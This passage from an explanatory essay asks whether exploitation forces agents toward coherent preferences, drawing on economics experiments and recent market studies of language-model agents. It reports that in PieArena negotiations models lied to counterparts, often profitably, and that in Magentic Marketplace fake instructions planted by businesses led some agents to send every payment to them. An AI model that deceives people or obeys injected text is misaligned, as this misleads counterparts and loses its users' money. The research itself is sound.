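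A buyer could avoid the problem by putting a fixed dollar value on each star, which would be coherent and sensible. Thorstad answers that agents with limited time often can't weigh everything that matters. That is plausible for a person with many decisions to make, but a computer could instantly weigh two features of three cars. The example shows that improving a simple rule with little extra effort can make it incoherent. How often an AI system would face this trade-off depends on how hard its problems are. Some psychologists, including Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, also give coherence a modest role in judging how well people decide.

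### Is it enough to be nearly coherent?

An agent that can't be perfectly coherent might still benefit from becoming more coherent. Thorstad summarizes a formal argument for this by Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona. On a range of accuracy measures, moving an agent's incoherent degrees of belief in a straight line toward the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate, whatever turns out to be true.

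For example, an agent might believe a claim and its denial to degree 0.6 each. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The agent scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the claim is true. If it moves to 0.55 each, it scores 0.505, and at 0.5 each it scores 0.5. Its losses to a bookmaker also shrink, since it would pay $1.20 for a pair of bets worth $1 at 0.6, but $1.10 at 0.55.

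Thorstad accepts these results but thinks they leave out how the agent arrived at its beliefs, since they only compare one set of beliefs with another. To have more coherent beliefs, an agent may have to reason differently, for example by using a cruder rule or fewer sources of information, and this may make its beliefs less accurate overall.

Bales thinks the argument about AI should also claim only approximate coherence. He expects competition to push advanced systems toward coherence mainly in situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Among humans, this might only mean removing inconsistencies that humans can exploit. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a machine goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, humans won't be able to see the circles either. Another machine might be able to see them, however.

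Being nearly coherent also protects an agent less against an exploiter than against chance, because an exploiter can choose the size of the bet. The agent that lost two cents on its pair of 51-cent bets would lose $20,000 if it accepted the same odds on a pair of bets with $1 million payouts.

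## Does being exploited make an agent consistent or only careful?

An agent that has lost money to an exploiter can change its preferences so that they no longer conflict, or it can keep them and stop accepting the trades that hurt it. Only the first response makes it coherent. Economists have tested how people respond by looking for inconsistencies in their choices and then making trades that exploit those inconsistencies.

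These experiments used preference reversals. A preference reversal means choosing one option over another while putting a higher price on the option not chosen. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported many of them in 1971, using pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

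The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, describe how a trader could profit from this. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The trader sells her the long shot for $5. She has only $2, so she pays that and owes him $3. He then offers to swap the long shot for the safe bet, and she accepts because she prefers the safe bet. He buys the safe bet back for $3, which cancels her debt. She has no bets left and has lost her $2. Economists call this arbitrage, a riskless gain from trading on inconsistent prices.

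The trader's first step is harder than it looks, because $5 was the least the woman said she would accept for the long shot, not what she would pay for it. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. If she would pay only $2.50 for the long shot, the trader would lose 50 cents on the cycle. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making people trade at the prices they have stated.

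### Four experiments

Arkes and his coauthors searched the literature and found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle these reversals violate. Only four tested whether people's reversals cost them money.

The earliest study is *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). Trading against people cut the average cost of a reversal by 39 percent but didn't make reversals, which were already rare, less frequent. In the example above, the trader's profit is the $2 gap between the woman's two prices, so a cut of that size would leave him $1.22. She could reduce his profit this way by moving her prices closer together while still putting the higher price on the bet she likes less.

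The later experiments found bigger changes. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two rounds of arbitrage. In a group with no limit on rounds, they fell from 55 to 1 after three. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the reversal rate started at 33 percent, halved after three rounds and was below 5 percent after nine. In *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007), only 2 of the 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

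Chu and Chu forced anyone who reversed to go through with the losing trades, so participants could stop losing money only by changing the choices or prices they stated. Loomes and colleagues find it unsurprising that people learned to do so. The experiment shows that people can quickly become consistent when they have no other protection, but not that they would bother to become consistent if they could refuse the trades.

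A better test is whether people stay consistent after the trader has gone. Chu and Chu found that people who had lost money on one set of bets also avoided reversals on a new set. In the 2003 experiment by Cherry and his coauthors, the improvement extended to hypothetical choices between lotteries whose prizes were experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Nobody could profit from an inconsistent answer there, so people who were only guarding against the experimenter had no reason to be consistent. Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, so people, at least, can apparently learn to be more consistent without losing any money.

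It is less clear that they learned to be consistent in general. They mostly stopped reversing by lowering their price for the long shot. Cherry and Shogren found that people also lowered their prices for other unlikely prizes, in tasks that could not reveal a reversal, which looks more like a new suspicion of long shots than a general habit of consistency. Someone who has learned not to overprice long shots will give consistent answers about these bets but may be as inconsistent as before about everything else. For example, people also contradict themselves when they judge two items together and then separately, and Arkes and colleagues know of no study that tested whether that inconsistency persists under arbitrage.

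### No money pump in 107 articles

The same review looked for people who had lost money through circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader's customer. None of the 107 articles it found showed a person being repeatedly exploited because of circular choices among three or more options.

Incoherence may be mostly harmless. Arkes and his coauthors lean towards this view, arguing that there is little evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off, or that they would fail to learn if it did. Another possible explanation for the lack of evidence is that hardly any of the studies included someone trying to exploit the participants, so they can't show what an exploiter would do. The work on preference reversals supports this explanation, since fewer than one article in 250 tested whether reversals left people worse off.

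But the four arbitrage experiments suggest why a long-running money pump would be hard to find even if exploiters were common. If a victim loses $2 a round and catches on after three rounds, the exploiter makes only $6, so he would do better to exploit many people briefly than to try to exploit one person for years.

Outside the laboratory, most people don't seem to need consistent preferences to avoid exploitation. Loomes and colleagues observe that blatant money pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks, and they think people's immunity to these probably comes from simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. Someone who follows that rule is safe from the fruit trader because they are careful, even if their preferences are still circular.

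### Can a market do it without an exploiter?

If ordinary buying and selling made people consistent, the rarity of exploiters would matter less, and some evidence suggests that it does. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that preference reversals became much less common over five rounds in which people priced the bets in an auction. Kim and Hoffman eliminated reversals just by letting people watch the lotteries played before they decided. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that people's choices and prices agreed more when they had a financial incentive to state their true prices.

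Loomes and colleagues got a different result when they ran repeated markets. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common. They suspect that some of the improvement in earlier studies came from people imitating the market price. In Cox and Grether's auction, the person who asked for the least sold the bet at the market price, which was the second-lowest asking price. If five people ask $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7 for the long shot, the market price is $4, below the middle asking price of $5. People who drift toward the market price will tend to ask for less next time. Prices for long shots have further to fall than prices for safe bets, so reversals become rarer even if nobody has noticed an inconsistency.

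A market can also replace one inconsistency with another. According to Arkes and colleagues, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found in 2009 that exposure to a market eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. Braga and his coauthors blamed a feature of their procedure, so other markets may not have this effect. A trader could still exploit someone with the new reversal by selling them the safe bet, swapping it for the long shot, and buying the long shot back for less.

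Markets also do a poor job of correcting errors because many errors go unpunished. Suppose someone bids $8 for an item that is worth only $6 to her. If the market price is $10, she doesn't buy it and loses nothing. If the price is $5, she buys it and still gains a dollar. Her mistake costs her money only if the price falls between $6 and $8. An exploiter who knew her bid and what the item was worth to her would charge her $7.99.

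### Keeping the preferences and refusing the loss

Philosophers have proposed several ways for an agent to keep inconsistent preferences without losing money. Gustafsson argues against most of them, but he is asking whether the preferences are rational, and he says he isn't trying to show that they are likely to have bad effects. A proposal could therefore fail by his standard and still stop an exploiter from taking the agent's money.

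Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that an agent willing to pay for each of several trades separately need not be willing to pay for all of them together. When the fruit trader makes his third offer, the customer refuses because it can see that accepting would leave it with its original apple and three cents less.

Gustafsson replies to a similar proposal that this is the wrong moment to object. The agent can no longer keep the apple for free. It is now choosing between a pear and an apple that costs a cent, and it prefers the apple. If it refused because of what it could have had earlier, it would be basing its choice on a sunk cost.

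The defense also protects the agent less than it seems to. By the third offer, the agent has already paid two cents and holds a pear, which it likes less than the apple it started with. To avoid this loss, it would have to recognize the series sooner. A patient exploiter could also leave long gaps between offers so that the agent doesn't connect them.

An agent that reasons backward from the last offer avoids the original money pump, but a trader can still exploit the agent by announcing his offers and beginning by asking for a cent to leave. Gustafsson shows how to extend this scheme so that the agent pays more than $1 million.

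In a smaller version, the trader announces 300 offers and will stop as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is to let the agent keep its apple for $3. The second is a pear for $2.99, the third a quince for $2.98, the fourth the apple again for $2.97, and so on down to a quince for one cent. The agent would accept any offer it reached, because refusing would save it only a cent and leave it with a fruit it likes less. It therefore accepts the first one and pays $3 for an apple it could have kept for free.

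An agent that ignored the announcement and considered each offer separately would not pay the $3. But an exploiter can use the original three swaps against such a short-sighted agent. A persistent exploiter can try both schemes and use whichever works.

Even coherent agents need some foresight. Gustafsson considers a trader who makes an endless series of offers. Each offer adds to the agent's money, but an agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that simply wants more money and looks at the offers one at a time would accept every one and end up with less than it started with.

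The agent could instead decide at the start to refuse all 300 offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It lets the agent keep both its apple and its money.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument. In one version, the agent still prefers the quince when the last offer comes but refuses it because of the plan. He considers it irrational to choose against your own preference. In another, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants the quince. The agent then escapes by giving up its circular preferences, which the money-pump argument was meant to show it should do. In a third, the agent makes itself unable to accept the last offer. Gustafsson objects that the original problem didn't include this option and that the agent might have to pay for it.

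The first version could still be useful to someone designing a machine. A program can easily follow a rule that overrides its preferences, and an exploiter earns nothing from such a program, whether or not the program is rational. The first and second versions may be hard to tell apart in practice. If an agent's preference is just whichever option it would take, an agent that reliably refuses the quince doesn't prefer it in that situation.

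Plans only cover offers the agent has thought of, and a persistent exploiter can keep inventing new ones. A rule to refuse every offer from a stranger covers them all, but it also makes the agent miss good deals.

Thornley's defense for agents with incomplete preferences is a rule that they never take something worse than what they turned down. He imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They aren't exactly indifferent, because adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make them prefer it. Without this rule, they might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar.

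Thornley's policy is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. A person who gave up the egg and a dollar for the album therefore refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. This doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't prefer the egg to the album.

He argues that the policy never forces such an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: its preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward. Suppose the policy rules out an option because it is worse than something the agent turned down earlier. If the only alternative were worse still, everything ahead would have been worse than what the agent turned down. The agent would have foreseen this and taken the earlier option.

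The two swaps are not a reliable way to make money anyway, as Gustafsson acknowledges, because the agent might decide to keep the album. He therefore designed a stronger pump. In terms of Thornley's example, an agent has the egg and $2, and a difference of a dollar or two wouldn't settle its choice between egg and album. The trader announces four offers and will stop when the agent accepts one:

1. He will leave for $1.
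2. He will leave for $2.
3. He will swap the album for the egg.
4. He will swap the album for the egg and $1.

A cautious agent reasons backward. It might accept the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks paying a dollar for an album it could have had for nothing, with no chance of getting anything it likes better. It would therefore accept the third. But it might also accept the second, since it has no preference between paying $2 to keep the egg and having the album. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, again with no chance of anything better, so the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1.

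An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't need to pay. Once it has refused to pay $1, it won't pay $2, and once it has refused a free swap, it won't pay $1 for that swap. It ends up with either the album or the egg, and still has its $2.

Gustafsson's book, which predates Thornley's proposal, discusses a similar rule, which is to follow your plan unless you prefer not to. He concedes that if rationality required this, his argument for completeness would fail, but he sees nothing irrational about departing from the plan when you have no preference either way. This objection matters less for Thornley, who wants to predict what advanced AI systems will do. He only needs such a system to have good reason to adopt his policy, and avoiding every money pump of this kind is a good reason.

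The policy is less attractive for an agent with circular preferences. The fruit trader's customer would accept the quince and then have to refuse the pear, because it prefers the apple it has already given up to the pear. That limits its loss to one cent. But the customer also prefers the pear to the quince, so the policy makes it act against its preferences, as the first version of sticking to a plan does.

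Thornley's policy also depends on the agent remembering what it has turned down. If the album's owner forgets having given up an egg and a dollar for it, a trader can later offer the egg alone for the album and keep the dollar.

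## What changes when exploiters must compete with one another?

None of the exploiters so far has had a competitor. The fruit trader's customer and the woman who sells her bets back at a loss each get offers from only one trader. If other traders were competing for these customers, the customers might lose much less, or nothing.

Laibson (2018) gives an example in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. Someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they believe that only apples from Laibson's own farm will save them, and he knows it, he can charge them up to $10 million, since nobody else sells what they want.

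*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a similar result for consumers whose preferences change over time. In a competitive market, no such consumer goes through a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. (The paper calls such a series a Dutch book, but it is really a money pump, since it involves goods rather than bets.) The result holds whatever the consumer believes about her own future behavior, even if she doesn't know that she will change her mind.

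### Three days of bread

Laibson's example is a consumer who has to spread her consumption over three days. Suppose she consumes bread, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the loaves she eats on each day. On the first two days she ranks her options by these formulas:

Day one: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Day two: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

On day three she just wants as much bread as possible. The logarithms mean that each extra loaf on a given day matters less than the one before. On day one she gives days two and three equal weight, but on day two she gives that day twice the weight of day three. She is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee this change.

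The comparisons are easier to check without logarithms. On day one she prefers the option with the higher c₁ × √(c₂ × c₃), and on day two the one with the higher c₂ × √c₃.

She starts with claims to 3 loaves on day one, 2 on day two and 1 on day three. A single arbitrageur, who values a loaf equally on any day, offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. Both options are worth 4.24 to her (before rounding), so she accepts, and he keeps about 0.17 of a loaf. On day two, after she has eaten the 2.91 loaves, he offers her 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46. Her new ranking values both options equally, so she accepts again, and he keeps another 0.16.

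She ends up with less bread on every day than she had at the start, and the arbitrageur has a third of a loaf.

Now suppose several arbitrageurs compete for her business. The first offer above totals about 5.83 loaves, so a rival could offer 5.9 and still make a profit. The rivals outbid each other until the offer totals six loaves and none of them profits. With six loaves to divide as she likes, she chooses 3, 1.5 and 1.5. On day two she has three loaves left and now wants to eat two of them that day, so she swaps back to 2 and 1.

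| | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

At the competing traders' prices, each of her trades exchanges one set of claims for another of the same total value, in this case six loaves. However often she changes her mind, she still has six loaves' worth. She can't end up with less on every day, because the total would then be below six. This holds even if the traders neither care about her nor understand her.

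This protection leaves her as inconsistent as before. She still plans one thing on day one and does another on day two. She loses nothing by this, so she has no reason to stop. An observer might not notice the inconsistency, because *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) shows that with logarithmic preferences like hers, a consumer facing fixed market prices buys exactly what some consistent consumer would buy. With this example's numbers, the paper's formula gives a consumer who always weights the three days 3 to 2 to 1. That consumer would divide six loaves into 3, 2 and 1 and never revise the plan.

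Even the lone arbitrageur punishes naivety more than inconsistency. Suppose the consumer has the same changing preferences but knows about them. She sees that accepting his first offer will lead to 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92. On day one, that is worth 3.79 to her, less than the 4.24 she places on what she already has, so she refuses. Laibson shows that the arbitrageur has no profitable offer that she would accept. The risk of such a loss therefore gives a consumer a reason to learn what she will want tomorrow, but not to make tomorrow's preferences agree with today's.

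### What the theorem doesn't promise

A consumer can trade at fair prices and still end up worse off, as she judges it on each day, than if the market had been closed. In another of Laibson's examples, she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 loaves for days one, two and three, and again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. On day one she values the final outcome at 4.24 and the original at 4.33. On day two she would also have preferred the original, since it left more for day three, and on day three she has half a loaf less. This isn't a Dutch book, because she has more bread on day one.

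A naive consumer reaches this allocation by mistake, because she thinks she is buying 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Someone who knows herself better chooses it deliberately, because she can't stop herself from eating into the third day's bread tomorrow and may as well eat some of it now. If she doesn't trade on day one, she will have 3.5 loaves left on day two and will divide them two to one, into about 2.33 and 1.17, an outcome worth only 4.12 to her on day one.

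She could avoid this with a contract that bound her to the original plan, but Laibson lists several obstacles. The contract would have to allow for unexpected events, she would have to know she needed it, and an irreversible contract would be risky because she might have made a mistake. It would also fail if a third party could undo it. Competition makes that last problem worse, because on day two she would gladly deal with any trader who offered to release her.

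The theorem also assumes that trading is free. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behavior. In the bread example, if each trade costs a hundredth of a loaf, the naive consumer pays to swap 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and pays again to swap back. She ends up where she started, minus two fees. A consumer who foresaw the second trade wouldn't make the first. The broker who collects the fees may charge everyone the same and know nothing about the naive consumer's preferences, so she loses without anyone looking for her inconsistency.

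Another condition is that preferences be separable over time, meaning the value of eating on one day doesn't depend on what the consumer ate on other days. Selden and Wei retell a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv, in which a consumer on day one cares only about what she will have on day three. On day two she also wants to spend, and the more she has already consumed, the less she wants to save.

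With suitable numbers, and equal prices every day, she would save 20 cents if she reached day two with 80 cents, but all 50 if she reached it with 50. So on day one she wants to get rid of 30 cents. She can't spend it on herself, because consuming more on day one would make her save nothing on day two, so she throws it away. If her preferences were separable, spending the 30 cents on day one would keep it from her day-two self just as well, and she would never need to waste it.

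The consumer must also know current and future prices, and those prices must not change. This is a strong assumption if many consumers keep revising their plans, because the revisions can move prices. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that even a simple three-period economy with inconsistent preferences may have no competitive equilibrium, that is, no set of prices at which everyone's plans fit together. The theorem does not apply to such an economy.

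### Charges that nobody compares

Traders can compete only on prices that customers look at. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies what happens when part of the price is hidden. In its example, a hotel room costs the hotel $100 to provide, and guests end up paying $20 for extras, such as parking and telephone calls, that they don't think about when they book. If the extras cost the hotel nothing, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, and the hotel breaks even.

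An honest rival, called Transparent, may not win these guests by telling them what the first hotel charges for extras. If Transparent charges $100 for the room, gives the extras away, and advertises the other hotel's charges, guests can then avoid those charges, for example by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi. If this is a $10 inconvenience, the first hotel now costs them $90 in total, which is still less than $100. They stay there, and Transparent has paid for advertising that won it no customers.

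No hotel profits from teaching naive guests, so the guests stay naive, even if there are many hotels and advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

Hidden charges survive only if enough customers are naive. In the model, the naive share must be greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price a hotel can charge for them, which here is 10/20, or one half. If 60 percent of guests are naive, the hotel earns an average of $12 per guest from extras, so it can offer the room for $88. Naive guests pay $108 including extras. Informed guests pay $88 and put up with $10 of inconvenience, for a total cost of $98, so they have no reason to leave.

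If only 40 percent were naive, the room would cost $92 and informed guests would face a total of $102. They would prefer Transparent, so hidden pricing would collapse.

The hotel makes no profit in either case. When 60 percent of guests are naive, each of them pays $8 more than the room costs to provide, which subsidizes the informed guests, who each pay $12 less than that cost. Competition eliminates the exploiter's profit but doesn't return the money to the victims. It also creates waste, because the informed guests go to $10 of trouble to avoid services that cost nothing to supply.

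There is some evidence that real customers overlook such charges. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although ink costs far more than the printer itself over the printer's lifetime. They admit that ignorance alone doesn't prove companies are hiding anything, because the information might just be hard to find.

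Experiments show more clearly how buyers respond. Laibson describes 80 eBay auctions in which the researchers varied the shipping charge. The total price, including shipping, rose from $7.54 with free shipping to $10.14 with a $3.99 charge. Buyers who noticed the charge should have bid $3.99 less, leaving the total unchanged. In 76 later iPod auctions, adding a dollar to the shipping charge raised revenue by $1.13 when the charge was hidden, but by only 66 cents when it was clearly displayed.

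Customers do learn to avoid charges, and according to research that Gabaix and Laibson cite, people pay fewer extra bank fees the longer they have been with the bank. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies invent new charges. Regulators could also require disclosure or cap the charges, though Gabaix and Laibson are wary of both.

This model seems to contradict the theorem about Dutch books, since competition protects naive people in the theorem but not in the model. The results differ because the traders compete over different things. The bread consumer misjudges herself, but she sees every price before she trades, and rivals bid for each trade she makes. The hotel guest chooses a hotel by the room price alone. Once she checks in, the hotel is the only seller of most extras, much as the lone arbitrageur was the only source of bread trades.

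The guest may also have consistent preferences and simply never have thought about parking. Hidden charges are therefore exploitation in the broad sense, and making her preferences more consistent wouldn't save her any money.

### Many sellers and confused buyers

Adding more competitors may not help much if customers can't easily judge each product's quality. Laibson discusses models in which identical firms sell to buyers who misjudge each product by a random amount and choose the one that looks best. A seller can charge more than its costs because some buyers overrate its product enough to choose it anyway.

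How fast competition removes this markup depends on how buyers' errors are distributed. If the errors are spread evenly within fixed limits, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 cuts the markup by 99 percent. If they follow a bell curve, the same increase cuts it by only about half, and with a million sellers it is still about a third of what it was with ten. With so many products to misjudge, almost every buyer greatly overrates at least one. The markup is proportional to the size of the errors, so sellers have little reason to make their products easier to compare.

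Exploitation can even happen through ordinary trading. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) considers people who look at one person who has already bought a lottery ticket, and buy one themselves if that person was pleased with the result. Suppose a ticket has a 99 percent chance of gaining $1 and a 1 percent chance of losing $200. It loses $1.01 on average, but 99 out of 100 buyers are happy with it, so nearly everyone who follows this rule will buy one.

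Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Like the hotel guests, these people are vulnerable because they have a poor way of judging what something is worth, not because their preferences are circular or changing.

Competition among sellers also affects companies and consumers differently. Mandler (2013), in *Irrationality-proofness*, shows that rational firms can drive irrational ones out of business if the rational firms have technology at least as good and can expand without losing efficiency. A firm that wastes its inputs then makes a loss at market prices and goes bankrupt. A household that spends badly gets less for its money, but it still has its income next month and can make the same mistake again.

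Whether an incoherent agent disappears may depend on how much competition it faces. A company that runs its factories with an incoherent system could lose to more efficient rivals even if none of them ever looked for the inconsistency. A household could use the same system for its shopping for years without similar pressure to replace it.

The number of exploiters is therefore a poor measure of the pressure to be coherent. An arbitrageur without rivals can take a third of a loaf from the naive consumer, but if a hundred competed for her business, she would keep all six loaves. The earlier estimate that an agent exploited in one deal out of ten would lose about $3,000 a year assumed that each exploiter kept the full $3. If rivals could see the same opportunity and bid for it openly, the agent would keep most of that $3. If the exploiters' profit came from a part of the price that the agent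 never looks at, they might compete just as hard, but the savings would go to someone else.

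## How do language-model agents fare as buyers, sellers and bidders?

A language-model agent is a language model with tools and the authority to act for a user, for example to buy, sell or negotiate. Researchers have recently tested such agents in markets where the other traders want a good deal but aren't looking for inconsistencies. These experiments give some idea of how much an agent loses in ordinary trading, when no one is setting out to exploit it.

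### An office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran among employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

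The company ran three more copies of the market to see whether a stronger model would get better terms. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

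Nothing in these results suggests that the Haiku agents had inconsistent preferences. When Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $40 and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked for $60 and got $65, because several agents wanted the ruby and bid against each other. Haiku bargained badly, but its owner may still have preferred $35 to the ruby.

A middleman could profit from this weakness anyway. By Anthropic's estimates, an Opus agent that bought an item from one Haiku agent and resold it to another would make about $5 on average ($2.68 plus $2.45). Making both Haiku agents perfectly coherent wouldn't reduce this arbitrage-like profit, because there is no contradiction in one agent selling cheaply and another paying a lot.

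The people who got worse deals didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The argument that users will drop the less competent systems assumes that they can tell which systems those are, and these users couldn't. Anthropic could tell only because it had sold the same items in parallel markets. Someone selling one bike could not make that comparison, though a business that made thousands of similar deals might be able to.

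The users couldn't have fixed the problem with different instructions either. Some told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on what they paid as buyers, or on what they earned as sellers once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices.

The experiment was small, and all the volunteers worked for the company that made the models. The price gaps may also be partly due to Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better. Some mistakes had nothing to do with bargaining. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, presumably because his snowboard hadn't come up in the short interview.

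### Buying from whoever answers first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment at Microsoft, a market in which language-model agents represented simulated customers and businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The customer valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and at nothing otherwise.

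The researchers ran markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, five times for each model. When the search tool gave agents only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. Going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

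Part of the explanation may be that the agents hardly compared offers. Most contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. With more businesses to contact, an early proposal was more likely to be a poor one.

Suppose a meal is worth $40 to a customer. One restaurant offers it for $24, and another would offer an equally good meal for $17 a moment later. An agent that accepts the first offer gains $16 for its customer instead of $23.

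If the cheaper offer had arrived first, the same agent would have bought the cheaper meal. It is simpler to say that the agent never compared the meals than to call its choice inconsistent, although the choice does depend on the order of the offers, which the customer doesn't care about. A coherent agent that cared a lot about finishing quickly would make the same purchases. The restaurant that profits only needs to reply quickly, and doesn't have to find an inconsistency or know anything about the agent's preferences.

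An agent that takes the first offer also loses the protection that competition gave the bread consumer in the previous section. If an agent buys before it has seen a second offer, a restaurant gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete to answer faster instead of improving their offers.

Some of the simulated businesses cheated by adding fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to a business that used fake instructions. These three models' customers lost through deception, which is exploitation only in the broad sense.

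The agents could not learn from a bad purchase, because neither they nor the market kept any record of earlier results. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### Negotiation contests

Contests between negotiators show more clearly why the weaker side loses. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts exercises from a business school's negotiation course. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each knows what every possible contract is worth to it and what it would get by walking away, but doesn't know either for the other side. The "pie" is the total the two sides gain by making a deal instead of walking away. For example, if a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, the pie is $40, and a price of $90 gives the seller three quarters of it.

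The researchers began with 326 models and screened them, for instance by checking that they would walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. In each of three scenarios, the 13 remaining models each negotiated with every other model six times in each role. The researchers also had GPT-5 negotiate with students who had just taken the course. In 68 sessions of haggling over a property's price, GPT-5 took an average of 60 percent of the gains from a deal. In 40 sessions about a job contract with several terms, the students took 54 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

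Some of the weaker models were bad at arithmetic. The researchers rated GPT-5's calculations as accurate 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.4 percent for GPT-4.1. A few models also accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away. ERNIE-4.5 did this most often, about 5 percent of the time.

Accepting such a deal is a dominated choice, and the closest thing to incoherence in these contests. But three of the four models that accepted such deals most often also scored below 16 percent on calculation accuracy. A negotiator with consistent preferences can still sign the wrong contract if it miscalculates what the contract is worth.

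Other losses seem to have come from poor planning. Zhu and colleagues gave each model a routine that tracked the other side's apparent priorities and set goals for each round. In scenarios with several terms to negotiate, the routine moved ERNIE-4.5 from 12th place to 7th, while the strongest models improved only slightly. It didn't change what any contract was worth to the agent, so the improvement must have come from better strategy.

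Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get a larger share of the pie, by about two percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lied in 23 percent of cases when there were several terms to negotiate and in 50 percent when there was only a price. The figures on lying are less certain than the payoffs because other language models judged what counted as a lie.

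Negotiators can also waste value when neither side outwits the other. In another job negotiation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached deals whose combined value averaged 80 percent of the maximum, compared with 87 percent for pairs of students and 96 percent for two copies of GPT-5. The Claude pairs missed contracts that would have been better for both sides. As with hospitals that have separate budgets, this waste doesn't show that either side was inconsistent.

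### Language models against simpler programs

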